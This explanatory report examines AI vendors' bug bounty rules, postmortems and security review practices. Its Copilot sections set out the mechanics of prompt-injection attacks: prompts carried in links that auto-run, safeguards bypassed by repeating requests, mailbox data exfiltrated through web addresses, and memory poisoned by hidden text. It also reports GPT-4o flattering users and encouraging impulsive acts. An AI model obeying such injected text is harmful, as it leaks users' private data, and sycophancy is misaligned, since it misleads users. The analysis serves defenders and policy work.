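*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, examined the published vulnerability reporting rules of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the research firm Gartner. Of these vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, not even an email address. About 40% ran a bounty, and the rest took reports without paying for them. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their rules.

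The table counts how often those policies accepted or excluded a kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a system's security goals, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
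| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The sample is so small that if two companies stopped accepting prompt injection, the share accepting it would fall from 71% to 57%. The other 250 companies don't specifically mention prompt injection and may well treat it differently, since companies that mention AI also tend to have more detailed policies.

Companies accept reports of AI flaws more readily when the bounty policy describes the damage than when it names a technique. An email that makes an assistant send out a user's mail, for example, is both a prompt injection and unauthorized access to data. A researcher reporting it might therefore do better to describe the stolen mail before the injection.

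Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, and most didn't pay extra for them. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary one.

The study sorts the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies tell researchers what to do with AI reports. Of these, nine, including Google, Microsoft and Atlassian, encourage such reports, and most explain in some detail what counts. Another 29, such as Apple and Adobe, mostly add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel.

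The 115 "silent" companies don't mention AI in their rules, but they may still accept AI reports. Cursor, an AI code editor in this group, has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on the user's computer. Of the 103 "restrictive" companies, only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 are in the group because they have no reporting channel.

Policies are changing quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between December 2018 and August 2025. In the first, the travel site Tripadvisor excluded reports about its AI product. Since then, 38% of changes have defined what a company accepts and 19% what it excludes. The rest cover matters such as rewards and testing rules. Seven companies made changes in 2023, and at least 20 did in 2024.

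### Comparing the rules with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about such problems. Like academic security researchers, the companies concentrate on technical attacks.

Part of this mismatch arises because the incident database relies heavily on news reports, which tend to cover visible failures such as an offensive chatbot. Companies may also handle offensive output through other teams.

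The companies generally changed their rules after researchers had described an attack. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the study explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. The study lists Asana, which makes project management software, as accepting prompt injection reports in 2020, but this date is probably wrong, because the study gives the month as March in one place and June in another, and the term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022. The companies may also have accepted reports of some AI flaws under their general rules before mentioning those flaws explicitly.

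The sample includes many companies that have added AI to older products, such as Google, Microsoft, Atlassian, Zoom and Dropbox. But Piao and colleagues excluded companies that only install an AI chatbot on their websites, and they warn that the results may not hold for smaller companies that integrate ready-made AI components. Their preliminary look suggests that these smaller companies' rules don't address AI flaws yet, so the 18% is probably too high for software companies in general.

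### Google's scope

Google added AI flaws to its reward program in 2023, partly to meet commitments it made at the White House that July. The announcement, reprinted in Dark Reading as *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, sorted reports by attack scenario, starting with "prompt attacks".

In October 2025, Google opened a separate bug bounty program for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that it pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope. Yet two of the qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* are prompt injections. In one, hidden instructions make Google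 Home unlock a door. In the other, they make an AI summarize someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

The two reports are consistent if Google pays researchers for demonstrating harm to a victim, and not for just getting a model to follow instructions. That rule is sensible, but to get paid, a researcher has to find the whole route from the hidden text to the harm, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. Someone who finds only the first step has little reason to report it, even though a threat modeler would want to know.

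Google also distinguishes security flaws from abuse. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security flaw needs a fix, but abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so the company should usually keep the feature and limit large-scale misuse. This makes sense for email, which spammers will always misuse. But the company can still drop the risky part of a new AI feature, and a team that starts by assuming the risk is inherent may not consider doing so.

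### Microsoft's scope

Microsoft launched its first AI bounty in October 2023, for the Bing chatbot, with awards of $2,000 to $15,000. ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* lists ways around the chatbot's behavior limits among the flaws that qualified. Microsoft has since renamed the program and extended it to Copilot in Windows, the Edge browser, phone apps, WhatsApp and Telegram. The top award is now $30,000.

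Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* now has a long list of exclusions. As of late November 2026, it normally pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, for extracting the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), or for problems with content. It also excludes types of flaws for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This is reasonable, because Microsoft would otherwise pay many people for variations on a problem it already knows about. But prompt injection has no complete fix, so Microsoft could be investigating it for years, and researchers would have less reason to check whether each new feature has the same weakness.

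Microsoft's $30,000 award is for older kinds of flaws, such as code injection. The company pays at most $8,000 for flaws in the two AI-specific categories, manipulating a model's responses and extracting information through those responses. A prompt injection that lets an attacker run code might still earn $30,000, because Microsoft pays the highest award that applies.

On October 20, 2026, Microsoft also began sorting reports into "Complete" and "Not Complete". Until then, a report of a critical AI-specific flaw earned $8,000, $5,000 or $2,000, depending on its quality. A complete report still earns $8,000, but an incomplete one now earns $800. A complete report must include a "reliable, minimized proof of concept" and meet the other requirements listed in Microsoft (2026). A reliable proof of concept could be harder to produce for AI flaws, since a model may follow a hidden instruction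 on one try and not on the next. A researcher who has found a real but erratic flaw could lose 90% of the award.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office version, had a dedicated bounty in 2026, but only for 30 days and for participants in a hacking event. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft now offers payments across all its products, including those that had no bounty before. A critical flaw like EchoLeak could therefore earn an award outside such an event, though Microsoft decides case by case.

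### Business software

Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for AI-specific flaws in Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, which companies use to manage sales and build their own apps. That is nearly four times the maximum for the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft raised the program's top award to $60,000 on September 14, 2026, according to *Microsoft、Dynamics 365・Power Platformのバグ報奨金を最大6万ドルへ クロステナント脆弱性を重点評価* (三村, 2026), a report on a Japanese security site. The exclusions are similar to those for Copilot, and Microsoft pays nothing for a prompt injection with no further effect.

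The award may be higher because Microsoft has more to lose from a flaw in Dynamics, where many companies share the same servers. Microsoft doubles the award for a critical flaw that lets one customer reach another's data. But having business customers can't fully explain the higher award, because the 2026 event for the office version of Copilot paid at most $8,000 for AI-specific flaws.

Asana was among the first companies to accept reports of AI bugs, but it excludes those with "no measurable security impact". Google and Microsoft have similar rules, so all three companies pay for a prompt injection only if the researcher can show what damage it does.

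### Are the reasons for excluding AI flaws good ones?

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies give for excluding AI flaws. They also describe the opposing view, that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model.

Seven companies excluded flaws because the model was behaving as expected. Skyscanner, a travel search site, called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This is a good reason to reject a report that a chatbot invented a hotel, but not a report that the expected behavior leads to a data leak. A product can do something unacceptable even when the model inside it behaves normally, and the editors in the IDEsaster research were also working as designed.

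Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrated impact. The objection weakens this reason least, because both are about results. If an attacker can only make a chatbot insult him in his own session, nobody else is harmed. But the impact can grow after the company closes the report, as the ServiceNow case showed. For instance, the company might later let the assistant send email. The team adding that ability could then use the old report, if someone kept it.

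Five companies, including Meta, excluded flaws that a researcher can't reproduce consistently. Reviewers need some way to tell a real flaw from a fluke, but an attacker can succeed with an attack that usually fails. If a malicious email works 5% of the time and the attacker sends 100 of them, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%, assuming the tries are independent. Under a better rule, researchers would run the attack, say, 50 times and report how often it worked.

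Two companies said that nobody could patch such flaws. OpenAI wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Even if the model can't be fixed, the surrounding product is often easy to change. Microsoft stopped Logue's attack by removing clickable links from Copilot's diagrams, without making the model immune to prompt injection. When nobody can fix a flaw in the model, there is a strong reason to send the report to the people who designed the product. Piao and colleagues suspect that reports about AI flaws may go to data scientists instead of software engineers, though they didn't study this.

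Finally, four companies said the risk was low, and GitHub described accepting it as a trade-off between security and usability. These companies are in effect publicly accepting the risk, which is reasonable as long as they reconsider it when the feature changes.

The argument from results also has limits, because false and offensive answers are results too, and a company couldn't afford to pay a bounty for each one. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell checker to refuse to correct abusive text. They want companies to track such content through a separate reporting channel, but they don't argue for putting it in scope.

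### A dispute over GitHub Copilot Chat

In 2025, the security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor did not consider this a security issue because an editor feature called Workspace Trust should mitigate it. Workspace Trust asks programmers whether they trust a project folder and restricts what the editor does if they don't.

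The disagreement is about where to draw the trust boundary. The vendor drew it around the folder, so once a programmer trusts a project, its contents count as safe. That is defensible, because a malicious project in a trusted folder can often run code in other ways. But many projects accept files from strangers, and a programmer who trusts a project may not have checked every filename. Workspace Trust is also older than Copilot Chat, so its designers could not have considered this assistant when they decided what the trust question should cover.

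Tenable, a professional security company, also needed four weeks to find someone who would take its report. It first contacted GitHub on July 9, but GitHub insisted on reports through the bounty platform HackerOne, which Tenable said it was unable to use. On August 6, Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat had become open source and that the project's instructions were to send reports to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, instead.

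Microsoft has rejected other reports about its assistants. According to TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection*, it told the engineer John Russell that four problems he had found in Copilot were not vulnerabilities under its criteria. Microsoft's bounty rules do exclude one of them, which exposed the system prompt. But Microsoft patched several flaws that the security blog Embrace The Red reported in the office and consumer versions of Copilot, and assigned a CVE number, according to the blog's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

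### AI-written reports and the restrictions of 2026

AI has made it very easy to write a convincing bug report, even for a bug that doesn't exist. According to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, confirmed more than 15% of the reports to their bug bounty before fake reports surged, but less than 5% by 2025. They had to read more than 20 reports to find a real flaw, up from about seven.

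Several large companies restricted their programs in 2026. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public program and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Private bounties are usually open only to researchers the company invites.

By August, Apple had capped how many reports a researcher can have open at once. A researcher who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days before filing again, though Apple lets people request a higher limit. Bynario, a team of seven researchers, reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, but the cap initially blocked it when it tried to report five of them. One of the flaws, in an old part of the Mac's screen sharing feature, could let an attacker take full control of the computer.

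On October 1, Google's bug bounty program for open-source software, such as the programming language Go, stopped accepting reports of product flaws. Google said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause doesn't apply to Google's separate AI program, so researchers can still report flaws in an AI assistant there.

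The surge in reports includes valid ones. Microsoft paid a record $20 million in bounties in the year to June 2026, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* partly attributes the record to a rise in AI-driven reports. If the new restrictions remove mostly invalid reports, reviewers will have more time for the valid ones, and companies may fix flaws in new features sooner.

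But the restrictions probably weaken bounties most for new AI features. Researchers who can have only a limited number of reports open at once will use them for flaws that are likely to be accepted and pay well. Under many current rules, those are ordinary code flaws rather than a prompt injection that works only some of the time. Invitations tend to go to people with a record of accepted reports, which shuts out newcomers who understand language models but have never reported a flaw. Reviewers also have no past reports on a new feature to help them judge which odd ones deserve a second look.

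A hacking event like the one Microsoft held for the office version of Copilot avoids some of these problems, because the company chooses the testers and asks them to test the AI feature. If a company held such an event before launch, the testers could find flaws before they reached customers.

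## What do companies learn and publish after an AI feature fails?

A company can pay for a bug report and fix the flaw without asking why its own reviewers missed it. A useful postmortem gives a timeline, describes who was harmed and how, and lists what the company will change. It also separates the technical cause (the flaw itself) from the process cause (why a review missed the flaw or never took place).

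In EchoLeak, part of the technical cause was a Teams service that would fetch any web address. The reason Copilot shipped with this weakness isn't public. Perhaps nobody thought of that service when they reviewed Copilot, or an executive overruled someone who did, or the reviewers judged the risk too small to delay the launch. The first would call for a better checklist, the second for a different person making the decision, and the third for a new estimate of the risk. If a company publishes only the technical cause, outsiders can't tell whether its next feature will get a better review.

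### Three accounts compared

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The case shows what can happen when a company changes a released product, although ChatGPT isn't a retrofitted feature and nobody attacked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

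OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while but had no pre-launch test for it. It released the update because of the positive user data, a decision it later described as "the wrong call", and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout was complete. OpenAI promised to let behavior problems such as deception block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. Willison (2025), who had found the company's initial explanation thin, compared the later one to a good outage postmortem. OpenAI still didn't say who made the decision or how many testers had doubts.

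Asana published much less about a more ordinary failure. On May 1, 2025, it released a connector that let AI tools work with customers' Asana data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI models to other software. On June 4, Asana found a bug that could show one customer's projects, tasks and files to users at another company, and took the connector offline. The security company UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug appears to date from the first release, so it probably went unnoticed for about five weeks. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

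Asana's status page at first attributed the shutdown to "maintenance" and didn't mention a bug until June 16, the day Asana notified customers, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). Asana promised a formal postmortem only to those who asked for it. When the same connector partly failed for three hours that November, Asana (2025) published a postmortem on its status page within three days, though only about 100 users had errors. That outage was easier to write about because it started at a supplier, Cloudflare, and exposed nobody's data.

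Microsoft lets administrators bar Copilot from using emails labeled confidential, but in early 2026 Copilot Chat summarized such emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Customers reported the problem on January 21, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft posted a notice to administrators on February 3, blaming a "code issue". The Stack reports that Microsoft started deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. That is plausible, since the users had written these emails themselves, but the safeguard was supposed to keep the text out of Copilot no matter who was asking.

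Tony Redmond of Office365ITPros thought the Sent Items folder would have been easy to test. He checked the fix by sending one labeled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. He wanted a post-incident report explaining whether the flaw had always existed or came with a later change, but Microsoft doesn't appear to have published one. The public notices also omitted how many organizations or emails were involved, TechInformed (2026) found. TahawulTech reported that some experts blamed the race to add AI features, but this is a guess without an account from Microsoft.

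| Question | OpenAI: GPT-4o update | Asana: AI connector | Microsoft: confidential mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the technical cause? | Training changes that together favored flattery | A bug in the connector's code | A "code issue" affecting two folders |
| Was there a review? | Yes, described in detail | Not stated | Not stated |
| Was the risk known? | Discussed, but not tested for | Not stated | In general, since a safeguard existed |
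| Who accepted it? | "We", with nobody named | Not stated | Not stated |
| What changed in the process? | Behavior problems can block a launch | Not stated publicly | Not stated |

Asana and Microsoft, the two companies that had added AI to an older product, did not publish what in their processes had allowed the failures. They may have investigated this privately. OpenAI probably had less to lose by explaining its failure, because anyone using ChatGPT could already see the flattery. If Microsoft admitted that nobody had tested the Sent Items folder, a customer could use the admission in a lawsuit.

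### CoSnitch and earlier Copilot flaws

If a company fixes the process that led to a failure, similar failures should become rarer. Copilot is a good test because researchers have attacked it repeatedly. On August 18, 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed a set of flaws in the consumer version. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the main attack, in which the victim clicked a link to Copilot's real website with a prompt in the address. Normally the prompt would stay in the text box until the user pressed Enter, but an undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run it as soon as the page loaded. The prompt told Copilot to search the victim's Gmail or another connected app, add what it found to a web address on the attacker's server, and open that address. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

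Another flaw let hidden text on a malicious web page plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions stayed until the user deleted them.

Varonis learned about the undocumented setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt couldn't run on its own. Copilot also described protections that had supposedly disabled the setting. If that description was accurate, Microsoft had fixed this vulnerability once and the fix had later failed. But chatbots invent details, and Varonis confirmed only that the setting worked.

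CoSnitch looks much less new beside the other Copilot flaws that researchers have disclosed since 2025.

| Flaw | Version of Copilot | How the attacker's text got in | How the data got out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Office | Email | Image address, through a Teams service | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Consumer | Link containing a prompt | Copilot opened a web address | January 2026 |
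| SearchLeak | Office | Link containing a prompt | Image address, through Bing | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer | Link containing a prompt, or a web page | Copilot opened a web address | August 2026 |
| ReLeak (three attacks) | Office | Email | Image address, saved file link or code | September to November 2026 |

CoSnitch mostly repeats Reprompt, an attack on the same product. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that Copilot had a safeguard against putting private data in a web address, but it checked only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. CoSnitch added the undocumented setting, the connected apps and the planted memories. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft fixed Reprompt on January 13, so Microsoft hadn't had a chance to learn from that repair. But Microsoft had both reports by January 13 and took seven more months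 to fix CoSnitch. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft hasn't explained the fix.

SearchLeak is stronger evidence that a lesson didn't spread. Varonis tried the link from Reprompt on the office version of Copilot and was surprised that it still worked (*SearchLeak*, 2026). Copilot's answer then included an image whose address contained stolen data. Microsoft's filter for blocking such images acted only after Copilot had finished writing, when the browser had already requested the image. The browser accepted images only from approved domains, but Bing's was one of them, and Bing's image search would fetch any address on request. The Teams service in EchoLeak had created the same kind of opening a year earlier.

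Some of these repeats reflect worse on Microsoft than others. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so new ways to mislead the model will keep appearing even if the company learns a lot from each one. But a service that fetches any address is ordinary software that Microsoft controls, and after EchoLeak its engineers could have searched the approved domains for similar services. That search would have been long at a company of Microsoft's size, and they may have done it and missed Bing.

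Microsoft fixed Reprompt in the consumer version, and there is no public sign that it meant the fix to cover the office version too. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* therefore overstates the case when it suggests that each attack bypassed protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish.

Microsoft's handling of a flaw in Word shows more directly how a repair can be too narrow. A researcher hid instructions in a document that made Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, which could then spread them to the next document. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft issued two fixes, but neither closed the underlying flaw. The researcher had given Microsoft 90 days before publication and then extended the deadline twice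 (En Klype Salt, *Context Collapse, Part 3*, 2026).

Microsoft's advisories rarely help trace such patterns. For CoSnitch, Microsoft published a severity score, a general category (command injection) and the names of three finders. One finder was a Microsoft employee, which suggests that the company was also looking for such flaws itself, but the advisory doesn't explain how this one got through review. Microsoft put at least four other Copilot flaws in the same category in 2026, including SearchLeak and those recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-33111* (2026). The number is hard to interpret because the category is broad. Microsoft also publishes some of these advisories purely for transparency, after fixing the flaw on its own servers, so a longer list may partly reflect greater openness.

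Microsoft (2026) announced a broader fix, a control that lets administrators keep all email from outside the organization away from Copilot. It would block the emails used in EchoLeak and ReLeak, whatever their wording, but not the links used in SearchLeak. It would make Copilot less useful, since Copilot could no longer tell Alice when a supplier's contract runs out if the answer was in the supplier's email. Microsoft has postponed the start of the release from July 2026 to January 2027, and the control will work only where an administrator turns it on.

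### The normalization of deviance

Repeated failures without a disaster can change what a company considers safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design wasn't supposed to allow. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to accept more damage. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, and a seal failed. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

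Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, applied the idea to AI companies in a December 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes. Rehberger argues that vendors treat a model's output as reliable even though the model may not follow instructions consistently, especially under attack. They let that output trigger actions with real consequences, and usually nothing bad happens. Over time, they relax their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

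A company could drift this way without skipping any reviews. Suppose reviewers approve an assistant that summarizes Alice's mail. A year later they approve access to her calendar, then long-term memory, then the ability to send replies. Each addition looks small compared with the version that has run for months without trouble. If the reviewers compare each version only with the last one, they may approve an assistant they would have rejected at the start.

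The record so far only partly supports Rehberger's account of normalization. SearchLeak and the delayed email control fit it, but Microsoft has also kept fixing flaws and has said openly that its older threat models didn't cover prompt injection. Contrary to that account, OpenAI made its launch rules stricter after the sycophancy failure.

### Perhaps the companies judged the risk correctly

Rehberger's critics could reply that large losses have been few, as one would expect if the companies had judged the risk correctly. Microsoft's advisories list SearchLeak and CoSnitch as not exploited, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers who found ReLeak knew of no real attacks. Software is also much easier to repair than a rocket in flight. Microsoft can fix Copilot on its own servers for every customer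 at once, which strengthens the case for launching early.

This is a serious objection, but a short period without a major theft can't settle the matter. Suppose ten widely used assistants each run for two years, and thefts are independent. If each assistant has a 1% yearly chance of a major theft, the chance of seeing none is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If the yearly chance is 5%, it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A clean record is therefore a little over twice as likely if the risk is low. That should shift a skeptic's view somewhat, but someone who started out fairly sure that the risk was high would still have good reason to worry.

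Some attacks may also have gone unrecorded. Varonis says that CoSnitch's outgoing requests looked like Copilot's normal web requests, and that planting a false memory left no log entry that security tools would flag. Victims might therefore never have noticed. Microsoft could probably learn more by searching its server logs for links that used the undocumented setting before August 2026. If a thorough search found only researchers' tests, the objection would be much stronger.

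Internal records would be even more informative. A company that had judged the risk correctly should have a risk estimate dated before the launch and a limit on how much risk it would accept. It should also have revised the estimate after each near miss and each new ability. If the company kept raising the limit to fit whatever the product already did, Rehberger would be right.

The most useful document on SearchLeak would be whatever Microsoft wrote after EchoLeak about other approved services that fetch outside addresses. A reasoned estimate of the risk from Bing would support the objection, while a note that the arrangement had never caused trouble would support Rehberger's view. If nobody wrote anything about Bing, Microsoft most likely overlooked it.

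## Is security review keeping pace with AI releases?

A note about Bing in Microsoft's files would show only how one company judged one risk. To learn whether review is keeping pace across the industry, someone would have to list every AI feature companies released in a year and find what share had a threat model covering the AI part before launch. If that share held steady while releases increased, review would be keeping pace. The number of reviews alone can mislead. A company that threat models 50 of its 100 new AI features one year and 100 of 300 the next doubles its reviews, but its share drops from a half to a third.

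No company or study appears to publish the share of AI features that get threat modeled. The available figures measure related things, such as whether a company has any process for checking AI tools, or how many flaws outsiders report.

### Surveys of companies

The closest figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), a survey of leaders in many fields. The other surveys come from security vendors. Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* lists the security practices its staff found when interviewing software companies. *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) is a survey by HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) describes a survey by Intruder, which sells security testing.

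| Survey | Who answered | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 leaders in 92 countries | 64% have a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% in 2025 | Makes review look better |
| Black Duck (vendor) | 121 firms with security programs | 46% review the design of high-risk applications | Makes review look better |
| HiddenLayer (vendor) | Over 500 security professionals | Testing AI with simulated attacks remains "uneven" | Makes review look worse |
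| Intruder (vendor) | 500 leaders | 96% lack sufficient testing coverage | Makes review look worse |

The World Economic Forum asked whether organizations had "a process in place" to assess AI tools "before deploying them". A company that checks one tool in ten can answer yes. The respondents included buyers and makers of software, academics and civil society leaders, according to AB magazine, an accountancy publication. For a hospital that buys a chatbot, an assessment may mean sending the supplier a questionnaire. The hospital may never assess an AI feature added to an email program it deployed years ago, because the feature arrives in an update.

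The rise from 37% to 64% is more trustworthy than either figure, because much of the error cancels out if the loose wording inflated the answers about equally in both years. Some of the rise could come from a different mix of respondents. Only 40% said their organizations reviewed AI tools periodically. Another 24% said theirs assessed each tool just once, which would miss a change of model or a new ability added after launch.

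Black Duck's figures are useful because they cover companies that make software. But these companies already run security programs, and Black Duck counts a practice even if a firm follows it only occasionally. Even so, only 56 of the 121 firms reviewed the design of high-risk applications, and only 37 used a defined process to analyze designs. Threat modeling requires this kind of design work. Far more firms, 104, hired outside penetration testers to attack finished software.

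In the same sample, 99 firms (82%) carried out what Black Duck calls a "security feature review", which checks the features that provide security, such as logins and encryption. An AI panel that summarizes email isn't one of those features, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks.

The next edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organizations. In its announcement, Black Duck (2026) called AI "the defining challenge in application security", but most of the AI figures it gave are about AI-written code. For example, it reported a 12% increase in the use of risk rankings to decide where such code is safe to deploy, without giving the starting level. A company could do this well and still not threat model the AI assistant it sells.

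HiddenLayer and Intruder have the opposite bias, because they sell more when companies think they test too little. Intruder's figure isn't specific to AI features, and "sufficient" can mean different things to different respondents. The figure also doesn't contradict the Forum's 64%, since a company can have a process for checking AI tools and still be unhappy with how much it tests.

### Counts of AI vulnerability reports

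HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced in October 2025 that valid reports of prompt injection had risen 540% in a year. It also said that 1,121 customer programs had included AI in their scope, an increase of 270%.

The number of reported flaws depends on how many AI features bug hunters can test, how many flaws each feature has, and what share of those flaws they find and report. A jump in reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean that review is falling behind. In this invented example, reports rise by 350% while the average feature becomes safer.

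| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI features open to hunters | 100 | 200 |
| Flaws per feature | 2 | 1.5 |
| Share of flaws reported | 10% | 30% |
| Reports | 20 | 90 |

Better review before launch would lower the value in the second row. HackerOne publishes figures relevant to the other rows but not to that one.

Bug hunters have become more productive. Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, reported that 70% of researchers were using AI to look for vulnerabilities and that autonomous AI agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports. The effect is even clearer at Wordfence, a security company that pays for reports of flaws in add-ons for WordPress websites. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that submissions have grown 453% since October 2025. By March and April 2026, most submissions came from people who said they had used AI. WordPress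 add-ons are unlikely to have become five times as buggy in about six months, so most of the increase probably came from the hunters rather than the code.

The number of valid AI flaws also depends on the rules for what qualifies as one. System prompt leakage was the fastest-growing AI category that HackerOne (2026) highlights, up 557% between 2024 and 2026. Microsoft normally pays nothing for such a leak in Copilot. If more of HackerOne's customers choose to accept these reports, the number of valid flaws rises even if the products haven't changed.

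HackerOne's figures for different years also conflict. An increase of 270% to 1,121 programs in 2025 implies about 303 in 2024. But in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), chief executive Kara Sprague said the number of programs with AI in scope had doubled in two years. Doubling 303 gives about 606, little more than half the number HackerOne announced for 2025.

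The most likely explanation is that the definition changed. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* describes the 1,121 as programs that included AI in scope or had received a valid AI report. Many programs could have qualified only through a report, because a bug hunter can find a prompt injection in a product whose scope doesn't include AI. If the newer count excludes those programs, the number with AI in scope may have grown the whole time.

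The counts of valid AI reports are just as hard to reconcile. HackerOne put the increase at 210% for the year to 2025 and 222% for the two years to 2026. If there were 100 reports in 2024, that would mean 310 in 2025 and 322 in 2026, or growth of about 4% in the second year. But reports of all kinds rose 76% in a year, according to McKinsey's spring 2026 interview, *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*.

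If HackerOne counted the same way each time, growth in reported AI flaws nearly stopped while bug hunters became much busier. Companies may have reviewed their AI features better, or hunters may have turned to ordinary code flaws, which AI tools find easily and bounties pay for more reliably. If HackerOne changed its method, the apparent slowdown may only reflect that change. HackerOne warns against comparing its surveys of security leaders across years, but these counts come from its platform, not from those surveys.

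How many of HackerOne's customers test AI is also unclear. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025* (2025) draws on 1,950 enterprise programs. If the 1,121 programs are all among them, they make up 57% of the total. Piao and colleagues found that only 18% of AI vendors mentioned AI risks in their reporting rules. Both figures could be right, since HackerOne's customers pay for outside testing, and published rules have often lagged behind what bug hunters were already reporting.

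### Threat models drafted by AI

Companies can also use AI to review more features with the same staff. Adobe's *Scaling your threat modeling program using GenAI* describes the company's platform for doing this. A product team supplies its design documents, and an AI model identifies possible threats, matches them to public catalogs of weaknesses and attack patterns, and suggests fixes. For critical reviews, a human security researcher also works through the design with the team. Adobe reports that its teams now create 80% of their threat models in under 30 minutes and that the platform has detected over 400 threats they could act on.

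The time saved could change the decision to launch, because a manager who refuses to wait six weeks for a review may well accept half an hour. But part of a threat model's value comes from the conversation that produces it, and a team that skips it may never discover that nobody understands the old product.

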